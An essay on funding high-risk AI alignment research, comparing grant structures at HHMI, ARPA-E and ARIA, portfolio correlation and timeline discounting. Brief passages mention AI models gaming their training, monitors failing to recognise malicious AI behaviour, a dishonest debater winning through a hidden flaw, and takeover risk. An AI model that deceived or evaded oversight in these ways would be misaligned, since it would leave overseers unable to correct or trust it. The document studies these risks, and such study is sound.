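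The $2.50 payment stands in for severance pay, and the evidence that it helped people find the school is weaker than it looks in the table. The last column leaves out people whose experiment ended early, who made up 18% of one group and 27% of the other. When Ederer and Manso included them, the effect was no longer statistically significant. The payment did lead people to try new locations more often in the first ten periods.

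The threat was harmful partly because the researchers had set the profit threshold at a level people could reach without exploring. A funder creates the same problem by accepting a milestone that low-risk work can meet. In other ways, the experiment was very different from alignment theory. It lasted about an hour, and the participants had no stake in lemonade, whereas many theorists would work on their problem for less money than they get. There was also always a better location to find, while nine out of ten programmes like the example bet have nothing to find.

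### Long grants for biologists

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them and advised him to drop the third, a plan to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. He took the money but spent almost all his effort on the third. The third project worked within four years, and the reviewers of his next application wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." He shared a Nobel prize for the work in 2007. He has said that his funding would have ended abruptly if he hadn't had good data by the deadline.

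Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) tell this story in *Incentives and Creativity* and then ask whether a more patient funder gets more results like it. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large private funder of biology, appoints scientists for about five years, usually renews them at least once, and lets them change direction at any time. The scientists regard the first review as lenient and focused more on whether they have taken on uncertain new projects than on what they have achieved. If the institute ends an appointment, it keeps funding the laboratory for two more years while the scientist looks for other money. A typical NIH grant at the time ran for three to five years, paid for a specified project and was hard to renew after a failure.

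The researchers compared 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers but depended mainly on ordinary grants. They weighted the second group to resemble the first in field, career stage, earlier funding and earlier successes. They estimated that an appointment increased the number of papers a scientist published by 39%, and the number among the most cited 1% by 96%. Compared with the other group, the appointed scientists also published 35% more papers that were cited less than any they had written before the appointment.

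If total output rose by 39%, a 35% rise in flops left the proportion of flops almost unchanged, so the flops are weaker evidence of riskier bets than Azoulay and colleagues suggest. The scientists' topics changed more after the appointment and were newer to the field as a whole, which is better evidence of exploration.

It is less certain that the terms of the grant caused the difference. The institute picks people it expects to do great things, and its judges may have seen promise that no weighting can account for. It also gives them generous budgets. The blog Nintil suggests that the effect may be too large to be true and that the approach is unlikely to work beyond a small elite.

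Alignment theorists are a small group, so that last doubt matters less here. A bigger difference is that the institute can choose people with a track record. When appointed, most of its scientists had run a laboratory for several years and had a major success without their former supervisor. They then published an average of 29 papers over the next five years, which gives a reviewer plenty to judge. Few alignment theorists have such a record, and a theory group might produce only three papers in the same time. Azoulay and colleagues also found that the institute's second review depended much more on performance than its first, so the institute is less lenient than its reputation suggests. A funder of theory could do the same by asking at the first review whether the group has really attempted the hard part, and at the second whether it has succeeded.

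### How ARPA-E manages its projects

ARPA-E, a US government agency for risky energy technology, supervises its projects much more closely. Its programme directors, all with research doctorates in science or engineering, meet each team at least once a quarter and rate its progress green, yellow or red. The National Academies note that federal law requires these directors to recommend ending projects that fall short. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) includes an analysis of the agency's internal records by Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney. The projects they analysed received an average award of $2.3 million, about the cost of one year of the example bet.

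The directors changed projects far more often than they ended them. At least 45% of projects had a milestone added or removed, and the share changed in any way is probably higher, because the database did not reliably record changes to a milestone's date or technical target. Of 440 projects, 25 (about 6%) ended early. The agency had no rule that automatically stopped a project. About 39% of projects had at least one red quarter, so a rule that ended a project at its first red rating would have stopped roughly seven times as many. A red project had about a one in three chance of a better rating in the next quarter, and some recovered after several red quarters in a row.

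A later paper, *Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020), found that directors changed projects, most often their timelines, more in response to poor results than to good ones. Goldstein and Kearney concluded that close management can make public research funding more productive when the funder also accepts a lot of risk at the start. ARPA-E seems to accept that risk. In another study, they found that its directors tended to choose proposals on which expert reviewers disagreed, and that this did not significantly reduce short-term performance.

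We can't tell from this whether the 25 projects were the right ones to end, or whether many of the other 415 should have ended too. We also can't tell from the records how often a director changed a milestone because the team had learned something and how often because the team was going to miss it. The National Academies point out that the agency did not systematically record the reasons. A funder of alignment theory could easily record them by keeping the original milestone on file with a dated note of why it changed.

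ARPA-E's close supervision would be harder to copy. A battery team can measure its battery every quarter, but a theorist may have nothing to measure for a year, and a quarterly rating would mostly reflect how confident the theorist sounds. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) suggests that this style of management suits research with a practical mission on young technologies. ARC's estimators might fit that description, since a contest can score them, but its search for a way to describe learned structure does not. ARPA-E also had hundreds of projects, so ending one rarely mattered to a whole field. A funder with five theory groups that stopped them at ARPA-E's rate would end only one group's funding every three or four rounds of grants, and would get little practice at ending grants well.

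### What alignment funders do now

The largest recent grant in the field has stages, but the recipient's announcement mentions no condition about research results. In 2026 Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, awarded $160 million to Resolution, the organisation that absorbed Timaeus. According to Resolution, $108 million is a base amount, and the other $52 million depends on "a combination of hiring success and compute needs". The base alone would pay for 18 programmes the size of the example bet.

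Hiring and computing are inputs, so the conditions test whether Resolution can use the money, a reasonable concern with a new organisation that plans to grow quickly. Meeting them is weak evidence that its ideas are right. Good researchers may be somewhat more willing to join a promising programme, but a well-funded one can recruit them even if it is unpromising. If a viable programme had a 90% chance of meeting its hiring goals and an unviable one had an 85% chance, meeting them would raise a 10% estimate of viability only to 10.5%. The conditions also give Resolution a reason to hire quickly and find uses for more computing, even if a smaller team would think better.

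One argument for this approach is that a strict test in the first year would mostly measure how fast the organisation had set itself up. Manso's model suggests that such a test would also push researchers towards work that is likely to succeed. The grant also leaves room for failure, because Resolution counts finding evidence of why alignment is hard as one of its purposes. But someone then has to decide which kinds of obstacle would justify stopping, and the announcement does not say who will decide or when. The process took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation, which left little time to agree on tests for several lines of research.

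Other funders may eventually provide the missing gate. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder for now, but Resolution intends to raise larger sums elsewhere once it can "demonstrate success" with partly automated research. It hasn't defined success, so later funders will have to define it when Resolution has a large staff to pay and a strong incentive to interpret its record favourably. They would be in a stronger position if Resolution published a definition now.

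The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project starts from research questions rather than an organisation. Its learning theory agenda lists problems for outside researchers, including several about SLT. One is whether the LLC, measured during training, can predict sudden changes in a model's honesty. Another is whether theorists can prove an upper limit on how fast a model forgets its safety training when developers train it further. AISI sets no thresholds or deadlines for these questions, so any gate would have to come from the individual grant. A funder could easily turn both questions into targets that a project could miss. The first needs a baseline and a set of models, and the second needs a deadline for the proof and a list of the training methods it must cover. Other items, such as the request for a systematic catalogue of unexplained facts about training, would be much harder to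 turn into targets.

Small donors sometimes create a stage by accident when they fund only part of a proposal. Timaeus once raised part of the money it sought for a series of projects on Manifund, a website where donors pick research proposals. Timaeus then skipped to the last project, partly because of the shortfall and partly because other work had opened up new possibilities. The donors who funded the series did not make that decision, though it may have been the right one.

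### How ARIA changed course

ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has come closest to setting the detailed targets described earlier. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme aimed to get useful work from powerful AI systems with mathematical guarantees that the results were safe. One part would build tools for stating and checking these guarantees, another would develop the machine learning to use them, and a third would apply both in areas such as power grids and supply chains.

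ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* call for proposals (June 2025) offered £18 million to one new organisation for machine learning work. ARIA had already paid a handful of teams to prepare proposals. It asked applicants to propose initial milestones, which it would then settle with the winner. It also asked them for a measure of progress on each of four objectives, a baseline from existing tools, and a forecast of how each measure would change over two years, allowing for general improvements in AI. Applicants needed promises of at least £3.6 million from other funders, which gave those funders a reason to examine the plan too.

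ARIA never awarded the money. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme's director, David Dalrymple, said the last four or five leading models had all been more capable than he expected. He now thought many of the capabilities he had planned to fund would soon be developed without ARIA. Near the application deadline, he told colleagues he would probably choose none of the applicants. The agency's chief technology officer replied, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple and the chief executive agreed.

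In 2026, ARIA also changed the applications part of the programme, cancelling the next round of funding for physical systems and shifting the focus towards cybersecurity. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA did this because faster progress had falsified a hypothesis behind the original plan, namely that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. Teams already working on applications could finish their projects, and a few might get extensions. ARIA did not change the contracts for building the tools, and it widened the scope of that part of the programme.

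ARIA stopped because circumstances had changed, as MIRI did when it turned to policy. No research team had missed a target. ARIA had asked the right question about this risk in its call, since a forecast of general progress in AI would show whether the new organisation was likely to add anything. Many alignment grants could use the same test at every gate. But ARIA reached its decision informally. Dalrymple said it had not occurred to him that he could abandon the selection so late until the idea came up in a conversation. With a scheduled review of the programme's assumptions, ARIA might have considered this before teams had spent months on proposals of up to 50 pages.

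The timing limited the damage, because ARIA cancelled money it had not yet awarded and let existing projects run to their planned end. Applicants lost their time and perhaps the outside money they had lined up, but no funded group had to close halfway through a grant.

### Three contracts for a theory group

For the example bet, with a group of five theorists, the simplest contract is a fixed term with no gate. It costs the funder 6 million dollars whatever happens. The group has reason to attempt the hardest part first, because an early failure has no penalty. But it can also drift, or continue with a dead idea because changing direction would be unpleasant. Like the people on a fixed wage in the laboratory, its members have no outside reason to keep good records of what failed. The group will also need a new grant when the term ends, so it may lose much of its freedom in the third year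 to producing results for the application. This contract makes most sense when nobody could expect an informative result within the term.

With a gate on results after the first year, the expected cost falls to 3.4 million in the earlier calculation. But the contract gives the group an incentive to choose a milestone it knows it can reach and to keep its doubts private until after the review. Some members may start looking for other jobs in month nine, because they can't risk losing their salary at three months' notice. In a group of five, one person leaving can cause the failure that the gate was meant to detect. Such a contract can work if low-risk research would not be enough to meet the milestone and the theorists have a university post or another grant to return to.

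The third contract has outside experts review the result and guarantees a wind-down payment if the programme stops. The payment covers salaries for a fixed period while people finish writing up and find other work. Manso's model includes such a payment when a funder has to end a contract early. The payment encourages the group to take a real risk in the first year and to report a bad result promptly, especially if the group receives the same amount when it is the one to recommend stopping.

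Six months of wind-down would cost 1 million dollars. The example programme misses its milestone 65% of the time, so the promise adds 0.65 million to the expected cost, bringing it to 4.05 million. If success is worth 100 million, the promise covers its cost if it raises the chance of success by about 0.65 percentage points, for example from 7.35% to 8%. That seems plausible if the alternative is a group that avoids the hard problem, although nobody has measured the effect in a theory group. Copying the Howard Hughes institute's two years at full cost would be a mistake here, because it would cost 4 million dollars, as much as finishing the programme, and the gate would save nothing.

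The outside experts are the weaker part of this contract. The field is so small that they are likely to be friends or rivals of the group. They can also all be wrong, as Capecchi's reviewers were. The National Academies cite a randomised study in which evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to those close to their own field. A funder can reduce the problem by asking experts only whether the group reached the result it promised, whether it attempted the hard part, and whether its explanation for any miss makes a testable prediction. The funder should decide for itself whether the agenda is still worth the money. ARPA-E's choices suggest that sharp disagreement among experts is not by itself a reason to stop.

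The funder should also set the wind-down money aside when it signs the contract. By the time a programme stops, the funder may have changed its strategy, as ARIA did, and want to spend the million dollars elsewhere.

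## Choosing a set of bets instead of a single one

A funder who backs only one programme like the example bet will probably get nothing for the money, however good the contract is. If the funder backs ten, each with an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that all ten fail is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the chance of at least one success is about 65%. A bet that will probably fail can therefore belong in a good portfolio. But if all ten depend on the same fact, they succeed or fail together, and the chance of any success is still only 10%.

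### How much correlation costs

Most real portfolios lie between these extremes. Suppose every bet fails if one shared assumption is false. In each row of the table, a single bet has a 10% chance of success overall.

| Chance that the shared assumption is true | Each bet's chance if it is true | At least one success in 10 bets | At least one success in 20 bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 65% | 88% |
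| 50% | 20% | 45% | 49% |
| 20% | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| 10% | 100% | 10% | 10% |

In every row, ten bets produce one success on average. Correlation matters because the first method that can align a very strong AI system would be worth far more than the second. A funder therefore can't show that something in the portfolio will work just by counting the bets, because the chance of at least one success also depends on what they have in common. In the second row, another ten bets would cost 60 million dollars without gates and add about five percentage points to that chance.

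A less promising bet can also add more to the set than a more promising one. Nine bets that share the 50% assumption have a 43% chance of at least one success. Adding a tenth bet of the same kind raises that chance by 1.3 percentage points, while adding a bet that has only a 5% chance of success but doesn't depend on the assumption raises it by 2.8.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, make a similar argument about safety methods used together. If ten methods each fail 10% of the time, and disaster requires all of them to fail, the risk is one in ten billion when the failures are independent and 10% when they coincide. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might defeat several at once, such as a sudden jump in AI capabilities or developers' unwillingness to make sacrifices for safety. They tentatively concluded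 that the techniques share many of these weaknesses, though with notable variation. They recommend that researchers often prioritize a technique that fails in different circumstances from the rest, even if it is more likely to fail.

Their comparison is based on reasoning, not measurement, and does not cover ARC's approach or SLT. It also concerns layers of protection, which are harder to diversify than research bets. The layers have to work together in one system, and some of the seven techniques are difficult to combine with the usual way of training language models, whereas research bets don't have to be compatible because one success might be enough.

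Gates let a funder make more bets with the same money. With its gate, the example bet costs 3.4 million dollars on average and has an 8% chance of success. A budget of 60 million dollars would pay for ten ungated bets or about 17 gated ones, and the 17 gated bets would have a 76% chance of at least one success. This assumes the funder can find 17 independent ideas and the people to pursue them.

### What makes alignment bets fail together

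Bets with different names can depend on the same assumption about how AI systems will behave. Geoffrey Irving, Resolution's chief scientist, gave the careers organisation 80,000 Hours an example from scalable oversight. Years ago at OpenAI, Beth Barnes ran experiments in which people debated physics problems before a judge who did not know the answers. She found and fixed several ways for a dishonest debater to win, but then found one she could not fix. The dishonest debater would give a long, complicated argument containing a mistake that neither side could locate, and the honest debater could only say that there was probably a flaw somewhere.

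Irving thinks other methods could run into the same problem once AI systems are too capable for people to check. One is amplification, in which a person breaks a hard question into easier ones for AI systems to answer. Another is constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against written principles. A funder with separate grants for debate, amplification and constitutional AI could see them all fail because of this one problem.

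ARC's agenda, SLT and the ambitious interpretability that Leo Gao defends all depend on trained networks having structure that people can describe compactly, so funding all three would be less of a hedge than it looks. Christiano considers ambitious interpretability quite similar to ARC's agenda.

Shared methods are another cause. *Towards Integrated Alignment* (2025) argues that most alignment efforts examine a model's behaviour or its inner workings, but not both, and calls for "strategic diversity". Bowkis and colleagues point out that AI research assistants add a new source of correlation, because copies of one model share weights and training data and so tend to make the same mistakes. Ten groups that used the same model to check their reasoning might all overlook the same error. Resolution plans to automate much of its work and to have models from different families check each other.

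Bets based on unrelated ideas can still fail together if they face the same deadline. If superintelligence arrives in two years, every programme that needs three years will finish too late. The small number of experts is also a problem, because the same people may propose one bet, review another and advise the funder on both. A mistaken belief they share can affect the whole portfolio.

A funder can ask each group to list the conditions without which its bet would fail, and then compare the lists to find the ones they share. The comparison will miss some. Bowkis and colleagues say human judgment is systematically flawed at certain tasks, including judging whether a body of research is broad enough. The 65% figure for ten bets is therefore optimistic, even if each bet does have a 10% chance of success.

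### Christiano's estimate for ARC

When Christiano returned to ARC in August 2026, he argued for its research as a backup to a highly correlated set of existing methods. He gave a 20 to 30% chance that those methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. Many researchers try to influence how models generalise from their training. Christiano thought all such attempts might fail if very capable models learn to do whatever training rewards, however developers adjust the details. Others build monitoring and controls, which might all fail once people can't recognise malicious behaviour even when someone points it out. Better ways to detect misalignment would still be useful, but developers might have no good response to the misalignment they found.

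Suppose a method has a 25% chance of failing. Adding a second method that fails in the same circumstances would leave the chance that nothing works at 25%. Adding an independent backup with a 10% chance of success instead would lower it to 22.5%.

Christiano gave ARC about that chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time. He estimated that its work over the next few years would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent, for example from 20% to 19.6%. That is a fall of 0.4 percentage points, or 2% of the original risk. The main part of the calculation seems to be:

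chance of success × share of the risk that success would remove × share of the success due to ARC's work now = 2%

He put a number only on the first factor. He wrote that success would cut the risk "by a lot" and that doing the work now significantly raises the chance of success. The second and third factors have to multiply to about 20%, for example 40% and one half:

0.10 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.02

They could be slightly lower, since his estimate also includes some smaller benefits. The result is proportional to each factor, so someone who gave ARC a 1% chance would expect the risk to fall by only 0.04 points. The 10% is also the judgment of ARC's own director, and ARC has no record of similar forecasts to check it against.

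The chance that existing methods break down limits how much a backup can achieve, although it does not appear in the formula. Suppose ARC helps only in the 25% of cases where those methods break down. If half of these cases would end in a takeover, they account for 12.5 of the 20 points of risk, and the product of the second and third factors has to be 32%. If a takeover is no more likely after a breakdown than otherwise, these cases account for only 5 points, and the product has to be 80%. Success would then have to remove nearly all of the remaining danger, and almost none of that success could have happened without ARC's present work.

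Christiano added that if every safety project with similar resources were as promising, some would pay off and the risk would be greatly reduced. Suppose each project has a 10% chance of success, and each success cuts the remaining risk by a fifth. Ten independent projects would then lower the risk from 20% to 16.3% on average, and it would take about 34 to halve it. If the ten succeeded or failed together, the average would be 18.2%.

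### What critics said about the estimate

One commenter questioned how existing methods could have a 70 to 80% chance of lasting until superhuman AI when, by Christiano's own account, current models are not aligned with what people want. Christiano replied that methods "break down", in his sense, when nobody can get competitive work from an AI system without it taking over. By that definition they have not broken down yet, and he thought developers could push them much harder. The commenter remained unconvinced. He thought that most alignment work consists of adjusting training tasks, and that few of the techniques in real use could work on much stronger systems. Christiano counted such adjustments as existing techniques and acknowledged being more hopeful about them.

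An argument came up in the exchange that Christiano considers one of the main ones against ARC. Existing methods might be good enough in principle, but developers might apply them so badly that a takeover happens anyway. ARC's backup would do little to prevent that, so a researcher worried about it might do more good by improving how companies use existing methods. Another commenter thought this possibility was hard to reconcile with an overall takeover risk of roughly 20 to 30%. Christiano answered that even if existing methods fail, people might still avoid a takeover by finding new methods or agreeing not to build uncontrollable AI.

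A commenter objected that ARC's plan obviously belonged with the other attempts to understand and influence how models generalise, which would make it a poor hedge against their failure. Christiano accepted the label but said the other approaches rely on generalisation being sensitive to details of training that developers can change cheaply, while ARC's methods would probably work even if every competitive form of training led models to game it. If he is right, ARC's plan is a useful hedge even though it is unlikely to succeed. There is no evidence yet from trained networks large enough to test this.

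Other commenters questioned how much success would achieve. One argued that alignment is a relation between a model, people's intentions and the situation, so even a complete explanation of the model's calculations would not show which parts of its behaviour matter. Another asked how ARC would preserve the meaning of the property it wanted. Christiano replied that present work deals with questions whose meaning is precise, and that for properties without a good definition he had some ideas but "far from a complete story". A third commenter warned that compact explanations of how AI systems think might help people build more efficient ones. These points would lower the second factor in the formula, and the last could make it negative.

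### Resolution's set of bets

Irving took a similar view of the odds when he announced that he was leaving AISI. He wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that he had no single bet that was "all that likely to work", so his next organisation would pursue several. The founders of that organisation, Resolution, described a portfolio of theoretical and empirical bets, "all of which could fail". They hope that any success would make people more confident, before anyone trains a superintelligence, that it will behave well.

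Resolution first sought $100 million to $150 million and said it would prepare to raise at least ten times as much if it could show that it was successfully exploring many lines of research. The launch announcement listed scalable oversight, learning theory (which includes SLT), heuristic arguments, game theory and personas, the recognisable characters that models adopt. Resolution planned to work on some of these itself and leave others to partners. In his later interview, Irving listed the initial areas as learning theory, scalable oversight, complexity theory, personas, agent foundations (the theory of how idealised agents reason and decide) and philosophy.

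Resolution's choice of bets depends heavily on who joins. A handful of research directors will control the direction, hiring and culture of their own areas, and all will report to Irving. Irving told 80,000 Hours that he has his own reasons for liking each area but wants colleagues who see the problem differently. He also invited theorists to propose areas that Resolution had missed. Choosing areas by who can lead them makes sense for theory, since an area needs a capable leader to make progress. But the available leaders may have similar training and beliefs, so Resolution could end up with more variety in its subjects than in its assumptions. Neither the launch announcement nor the interview specifies a result that would end one of the bets.

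Resolution's founders think safety research at the large AI companies has "collapsed into too few total bets" and worry that the same could happen to them. In *Import AI 461*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark thought organisations like Resolution improved the chance of better alignment techniques, and described Resolution's bets as under-resourced. Resolution also plans to give a small part of its funding to researchers elsewhere, according to *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Those grants could add more diversity than a seventh internal team, because the recipients would not share Resolution's management.

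Resolution expects its bets to help one another. For example, game theory might show that a debate between AI systems has a safe equilibrium, a state in which neither side gains by changing its behaviour. Learning theory would still have to show whether ordinary training reaches that equilibrium. Suppose there are five independent areas, each with a 10% chance of full success and a 20% chance of a partial success that is useless alone. The chance of at least one full success is 41%. If any two partial successes could be combined into a working method, the chance of having one would rise to 59%.

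That is generous, because most pairs of partial results probably don't fit together. When a method needs two particular bets to succeed, correlation has the opposite effect. If each bet has a 10% chance, both succeed 1% of the time when they are independent and 10% of the time when they always succeed or fail together. A funder should therefore ask whether the bets are alternatives or parts of one plan. Resolution's bets include both kinds. Irving's own favourite combines personas, learning theory and scalable oversight, with each making up for gaps in the others.

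### The case for fewer bets

A theory group below a certain size may achieve little. Suppose a programme with five people has a 10% chance of success, while one person working alone has a 1% chance. Ten people in two such groups have a 19% chance of at least one success, but the same ten working alone on separate ideas have less than a 10% chance. Resolution argues for putting several areas in one organisation. If separate groups exchange ideas only every six months, and superintelligence arrives within a few years, they will have few chances to build on each other's work.

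Experienced people are scarcer than money. Resolution acknowledges that new groups already struggle to find senior researchers to lead them, and that it may make the shortage worse by recruiting the same people. It doesn't plan to train researchers who still need a lot of mentoring. A larger portfolio at Resolution could therefore mean fewer independent groups elsewhere and a less diverse field overall.

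Concentrating on one bet also makes sense if it is clearly the best. One bet with a 30% chance is better than ten independent bets with a 3% chance each, which together have a 26% chance of at least one success. But it is hard to know which bet has the 30% chance. Irving would not put all resources into his favourite bet even if superintelligence seemed close. He thinks extra computing power usually brings diminishing returns within one area, so the last million dollars would probably do more good in another area. He also expects people to keep disagreeing about how close superintelligence is until it arrives, and doesn't want staff to fear losing all their resources at the last minute.

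Diminishing returns are a good reason to spread money among areas that already have enough people. In areas with too few, each new person may add more than the last, which is a reason to concentrate money instead. A funder with ten theorists should probably fill two or three groups before starting a fourth.

Diversification can also become an excuse for never stopping anything, because nearly every bet adds something to a portfolio. Adding a bet with a 1% chance of success to ten independent ones at 10% raises the chance of at least one success from 65.1% to 65.5%, so its supporters can truthfully say that it improves the portfolio. But a new 10% bet would add ten times as much. Diversity is a reason to keep a weak bet only if it would succeed in circumstances where the others fail, and no available alternative would do so for similar funding.

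### Judging a bet against the others

A programme considered on its own should continue if its expected value exceeds the cost of finishing it. In a portfolio, it must also be a better use of its people than the next idea they could work on. After missing its milestone, the example bet has a 3% chance of being viable and needs another $4 million, so continuing it gives about 0.8 percentage points of success probability per million. A new bet of the same kind, with a gate, gives about 2.4 points per million, or about 1.5 if the team needs a year at full cost to learn the new subject.

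So when money or people are limited and a good alternative exists, the funder should stop after missing the milestone even if success would be worth billions, because success at the new bet would be worth as much. Considered alone, the programme would have been worth continuing if success were worth more than 130 million dollars. That threshold may apply again if the specialists would leave the field instead of moving to the new bet. A kill criterion for one bet in a portfolio should therefore specify the alternative, and the funder should check at the gate that it still exists.

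Considering the portfolio as a whole can also give a funder reason to end a bet that has met its milestones, if another group is now likely to solve the same problem sooner. It can also be a reason to keep a bet that has missed a milestone, if every other bet depends on an assumption that has begun to look doubtful. To make either decision, the funder has to review the programmes together. These reviews need not conflict with Irving's promise to avoid sudden cuts, because a date and a rule agreed a year earlier give people plenty of warning.

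A failed bet can still help the others if its researchers find out why it failed. Irving wants Resolution to celebrate obstacles as much as successes, as complexity theorists do. Some of the best-known results on whether P equals NP are proofs that whole families of methods can't settle the question. A similar result in alignment could save several groups from spending years on an approach that can't work. They learn much less if a group reports only that it ran out of time.

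### One test for two bets

Suppose two bets, A and B, share an assumption that has a 40% chance of being true. If it is true, each bet has a 25% chance of being viable. If it is false, neither is viable. Each bet therefore starts with a 10% chance, as before. If A misses its own milestone, its chance falls to 3%, but B's falls only to 8.8%, because A could easily have missed for reasons unrelated to B.

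Now suppose someone can test the assumption itself for half a million dollars before either bet starts. The test comes out positive 90% of the time if the assumption is true and 20% of the time if it is false. A negative result lowers each bet's chance of success to about 2%, and a positive one raises it to about 19%. The table compares giving each bet only its own gate with running the shared test first and starting the bets only if the result is positive.

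| | Own gates only | Shared test first |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of both bets | $6.8 million | $3.9 million |
| Chance of at least one success | 14.4% | 13.0% |

The shared test saves about 40% of the cost but gives up a tenth of the chance of success. It is worth running and acting on if the first success is worth less than about 200 million dollars. Above that value, the funder would need a test that rejects a true assumption less often.

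Two groups that test the assumption separately would duplicate the work, and each might design the test around what its own method does well. Each could also blame a failure on its method instead of the assumption. It would be better for them to agree on one test, have someone outside both groups run it, and say beforehand how a failure would change their plans.

ARC and the SLT researchers could start by working on the same trained networks. AlgZoo's would suit this because they are public and small enough to study completely. ARC would try to estimate how often each network gives a wrong answer, and the SLT group would try to predict from the training data which of two rules a network learns. If only one group succeeded, the other group's method would probably be at fault. If both failed on every network above a certain size, the assumption that people can describe learned structure compactly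 would look much weaker, and the funder would have a reason to review both grants at once.

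## What short timelines do to research that pays off late

The calculations so far count a success as equally valuable whenever it comes. But developers can use a new method for aligning very strong AI only if they have it before they build that AI. A funder should therefore multiply the value of success by the probability that the result arrives in time.

### A discount for arriving late

If the risk of running out of time is the same every year, that probability is

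exp(−hD),

where D is the payoff lag in years and h is the yearly rate at which the deadline arrives. The deadline is the point after which a new method can no longer help. At a rate of 0.2, there is an 18% chance that it comes within a given year and an even chance that it comes within three and a half years.

Suppose success in the example bet is worth $200 million and the lag is five years, with three years of research followed by two in which developers turn the result into something they can use. The table gives the discounted value of success in millions of dollars.

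| Yearly rate h | Even odds of the deadline within | At the start | At the gate | At the start, if the lag is halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 14 years | 156 | 164 | 176 |
| 0.2 | 3.5 years | 74 | 90 | 121 |
| 0.35 | 2 years | 35 | 49 | 83 |
| 0.7 | 1 year | 6 | 12 | 35 |

The value is higher at the gate because a year has passed without the deadline arriving, and only four years of lag remain.

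Without the discount, success is worth more than the 130 million needed to justify continuing after a miss, so the funder could ignore the gate. At a rate of 0.2, the bet is still worth starting, but success is worth only 90 million at the gate, so the funder should stop after a miss. At 0.35, success is worth 35 million at the start, less than the 42.5 million needed to justify the bet even with its gate. Halving the lag at the same cost raises that value to 83 million, so the bet is again worth starting.

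A programme that was not worth starting may still be worth finishing. Suppose a funder had started one anyway at a rate of 0.35, and it reached its milestone. The funder would then have a 23% chance of a success worth 49 million, which has an expected value of about 11 million. Finishing would cost 4 million.

If success is worth 200 million, the gated bet makes sense to start only if the lag is under 7.7 years at a rate of 0.2, 4.4 years at 0.35, or 2.2 years at 0.7.

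### What the formula leaves out

Nobody knows h, and that uncertainty makes research with a long lag more valuable. Suppose a funder thinks h is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.35. At the average rate of 0.2, success would be worth 74 million, but averaging its value at the two rates gives 95 million. With a lag of ten years the difference is larger, 27 million against 64 million. Nearly all of that 64 million comes from the slow scenario, so a funder of this research needs to know the probability of slow progress more than the average arrival date of AI.

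The formula also includes only the value of the final result. If a fifth of that value came from a partial result after two years, success at a rate of 0.35 would be worth 48 million instead of 35 million, enough to justify starting. This is a reason to prefer programmes that produce usable tools along the way, as the SLT researchers did when they corrected a reward model.

Another omission is that success may be worth more in some scenarios than in others. Suppose it is worth 800 million in the quarter of cases where other alignment methods fail, and nothing otherwise, so the average is still 200 million. If those failures all happen when progress is slow and the rate is 0.05, the discounted value is 156 million. If they all happen when progress is fast and the rate is 0.35, it is 35 million. Either case is arguable. A sudden jump in AI capabilities is a likely cause of failure and leaves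 little time. But visible failures might also frighten governments and companies into slowing down, and then a late result would arrive when people most needed it.

Finally, the funder would stop paying if the deadline came mid-programme. At a rate of 0.35, this saving lowers the value needed to justify the bet from 42.5 million to about 35.5 million, but the bet still falls just short.

### Older arguments about when to do the work

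In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord gave a reason to wait, which he called nearsightedness. Someone who spends ten years on a distant danger may discover that it was the wrong danger or the wrong approach, or that others would have done the work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done early has less than a tenth of the value it would have later. He suggested spending the early years choosing a direction, improving skills and organisations, and recruiting others, because these benefit all the later work.

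Ord also gave a reason to start research early. Some projects have many stages that must be done in order, like the floors of a skyscraper, so extra people cannot make up for a late start. He was less certain of this effect than of the others, and noted that business examples seemed to involve a couple of years at most.

Ord used surveys that put human-level AI 25 to 35 years away. Nearsightedness is a weaker reason to wait when only a few years may be left, because researchers can already study systems of roughly the kind they worry about. Christiano thinks his 2016 description of what he expected transformative AI to look like fits the AI of 2026, and he suspects that even less will change before AI becomes broadly superhuman. Ord also made an exception for early research that helps people choose a direction. The example bet's first year fits that exception, since it mainly produces evidence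 about where the next 4 million dollars should go.

Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, added an argument for preparing for early deadlines even if they are unlikely. He compared work that helps if AI comes within 20 years with work that helps if it comes 20 to 70 years away. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, he argued, each doubling of the total effort adds about the same chance of solving it. An extra year of work therefore does more good where the total will be small, and the total will be small if AI comes soon. The value of extra work for the early case, relative to the late one, is

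relative likelihood × relative usefulness of today's work × (total work in the late case / total work in the early case).

The median guesses from his colleagues were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3, so work for the early case came out about three times as valuable even though that case was much less likely. In a second model, where work done now attracts more work later, the late case came out ahead by a factor of 1.5. The lowest guesses give 0.12 in the first model and the highest give 153, so Cotton-Barratt was right not to treat the results as conclusive.

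Today the early case would be the next two or three years, so a theory that takes five years to pay off could help only in the late case. AI systems may be doing much of the research by then, which strengthens Cotton-Barratt's argument against work that pays off late. Five extra person-years would increase a total of 50 by 10%, but a total of 50,000 by only 0.01%.

That comparison treats all person-years as interchangeable, but MIRI's Nate Soares argued in *a note about differential technological development* that they aren't. He imagined that aligning AI takes 1,000 person-years of research, of which 900 can be done in parallel, in five-year pieces. The other 100 form four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people help. If AI is 26 years away, losing two of those years is fatal because it leaves too little time for the 25-year pieces, even if all the parallel work gets done. Soares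 thought that theoretical work depends most on unbroken time, because each new set of concepts grows out of the faults of the last. He also found that strong theorists seldom speed one another up, since each tends to set off in a new direction.

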